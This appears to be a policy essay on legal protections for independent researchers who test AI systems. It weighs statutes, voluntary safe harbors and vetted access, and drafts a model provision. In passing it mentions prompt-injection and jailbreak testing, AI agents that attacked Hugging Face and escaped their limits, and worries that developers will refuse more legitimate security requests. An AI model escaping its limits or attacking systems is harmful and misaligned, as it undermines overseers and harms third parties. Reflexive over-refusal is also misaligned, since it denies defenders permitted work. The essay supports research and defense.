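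Disclose.io worries that developers will respond to these laws by refusing more requests that look like hacking. The laws apply only to disasters that cause over $1 billion in damage or that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people under Michigan's bill, or more than 50 under California's law and those modeled on it. No ordinary test comes near these thresholds. But developers have to comply before a disaster happens, so they restrict capabilities that might contribute to one, often the same ones that defenders need. Disclose.io labels this an inference, and it is a plausible one. AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed, so it will be hard to tell how much the laws increase refusals.

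### The November 2026 liability guidance

In November 2026 the White House considered protection for companies that report problems. President Trump's AI task force discussed relief from liability at a meeting on November 12, but published accounts differ about who would benefit.

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites a spokesperson's statement on options to help critical infrastructure providers disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled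 cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed, and quotes its reference to organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

None of these descriptions includes outside researchers among those the relief covers. Even if it covered them, it would not help them much, because it restrains regulators, while a researcher's main worries are the company's lawyers and the staff who can close her account. A company considering whether to rely on the relief should read the task force's own text, since these descriptions differ even on whether it is for AI developers or for the victims of attacks.

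Liability relief for companies is also controversial. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* criticizes a Senate proposal to limit the liability of major technology firms at a time of growing threats from AI. A safe harbor for researchers raises less of this concern because it removes a legal claim that the company with the flawed product could bring against them, while leaving that company just as answerable to its customers.

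### The case for a statute

A statute binds companies that would never offer a safe harbor voluntarily. Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. Their legal departments were cautious and had no reason to offer a safe harbor that the law didn't require. A statute can also restrain prosecutors, and it stays in force after a company changes its policy or is sold.

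FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, made much the same argument on behalf of companies, saying they would hesitate to share vulnerabilities with the federal clearinghouse Gold Eagle if doing so exposed them to liability or damaged their reputations. If companies need protection before they will report flaws, graduate students have a stronger claim to it because they don't have legal departments.

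Critics can reply that AI companies close researchers' accounts more readily than they sue, and that a law against lawsuits wouldn't reopen those accounts. Protection that is too narrow could also do harm. For example, a company might assume that any researcher who uses a technique on Portugal's banned list is dishonest. Statutes can also be temporary. The 2015 law that protects American businesses when they share information about digital threats is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA.

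These are good reasons to draft legislation carefully, but they don't rule it out. A law can cover terms of service and researchers' access as well as lawsuits. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros under that act, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data independently. The case involved social media posts rather than chatbot answers, but it shows that a regulator can treat an anti-research clause as a violation.

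### The case for voluntary commitments

A company can publish a safe harbor in a week and update it when a new kind of test appears. OpenAI extended its own in January 2024 without waiting for a law. The owner of a system can also authorize research, which takes little effort with HackerOne's standard text. The Federal Trade Commission may bring a claim for deceptive conduct against a company that publishes a promise and then breaks it.

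Voluntary promises have a mixed record at best. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. In its 2025 brief, Stanford HAI called the implementation uneven because companies rewarded security findings but few gave concrete protection to safety research. The pledge was vague enough that a company could claim to have kept it by paying for reports of login bugs, even if it banned jailbreaks.

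Newer voluntary guidance has a similar weakness. On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The practices include channels for receiving reports and the use of independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A reporting channel is useful but doesn't protect the person who reports. The agencies also count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the flaw in Test A would not by itself be a control incident under their definition.

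Companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join a voluntary system, and such a system can't cover a developer that prefers to stay out. Meta, for example, refused to sign the European code, though its refusal doesn't show that it is hiding anything.

### The case for vetted access only

Some people would rather protect only researchers approved by a company or public body. Approved researchers can work with more powerful or less restricted models, and the approving body can check their identity, security and reasons. Anthropic's verification program already works this way in cybersecurity, and Lawfare describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Vetting also answers the strongest objection to an open safe harbor for Test C, that someone seeking weapons information can claim to be a researcher.

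But a company that vets researchers can exclude its critics, and a public body can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI safety center, whose staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August 2026 the administration finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced models without publishing it. Applicants can't challenge a refusal if they don't know the criteria. The government may also want to give fewer people access than the developer does. Lawfare cites a report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its Mythos model to another 70 companies.

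A system for approved researchers also does not cover people who find flaws by accident or have no institution behind them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI companies disclosed several other incidents in which agents had escaped their limits. CNA notes that companies disclosed some of these incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### A law that separates ordinary tests from dangerous ones

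A legislature could use open access and vetted access where the objections to each are weakest. It could protect ordinary tests, like A and B, without registration and require approval for the most dangerous ones, such as tests that could produce real help with a weapon. A hypothetical provision might read as follows.

> (1) A person who tests a publicly available AI system commits no offense, and owes no damages, if the main purpose of the test is to find, measure or fix behavior that can cause harm, and the person takes reasonable care not to harm others. (2) Once the person produces evidence of that purpose and care, the prosecutor or claimant must disprove it. (3) A contract term is void to the extent that it forbids such testing or the publication of accurate results. (4) A provider may not restrict an account because of such testing, but may stop a test that endangers others or places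 an unreasonable load on its service. (5) The person must promptly report any security vulnerability to the provider, and may not publish the details of a working attack until the provider has had 90 days to fix it. (6) A test meant to obtain substantial help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons qualifies only if an independent body has approved it. That body must publish its criteria and give reasons for any refusal.

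In Test A, the researcher would have to report the prompt injection promptly and wait up to 90 days before publishing the exact message. The auditor in Test B would have no duty to report, because discrimination isn't a security vulnerability. She could run her script despite the company's terms, and the company couldn't close her account over results it disliked. In Test C, the researcher would need approval before trying to obtain instructions for a toxic agent. If she came across them unintentionally while testing something else, she would keep her protection.

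Companies would object most to clause 4, because it obliges them to keep serving someone they would rather exclude. Their concern about cost is reasonable, and the Register of Copyrights shared it in 2024. But an auditor who sends 5,000 prompts through a paid API pays the same price as any other customer, and the clause lets the company stop a test that strains its service. Proof is a harder problem, because a company can nearly always find another rule that a banned researcher has broken. A court would have to decide whether the company would have closed the account anyway. Employment tribunals face the same question when an employer says it dismissed a whistleblower for poor performance. They don't always get it right, but they can order the employer to produce its records. An outside researcher currently has little chance of seeing an AI company's records.
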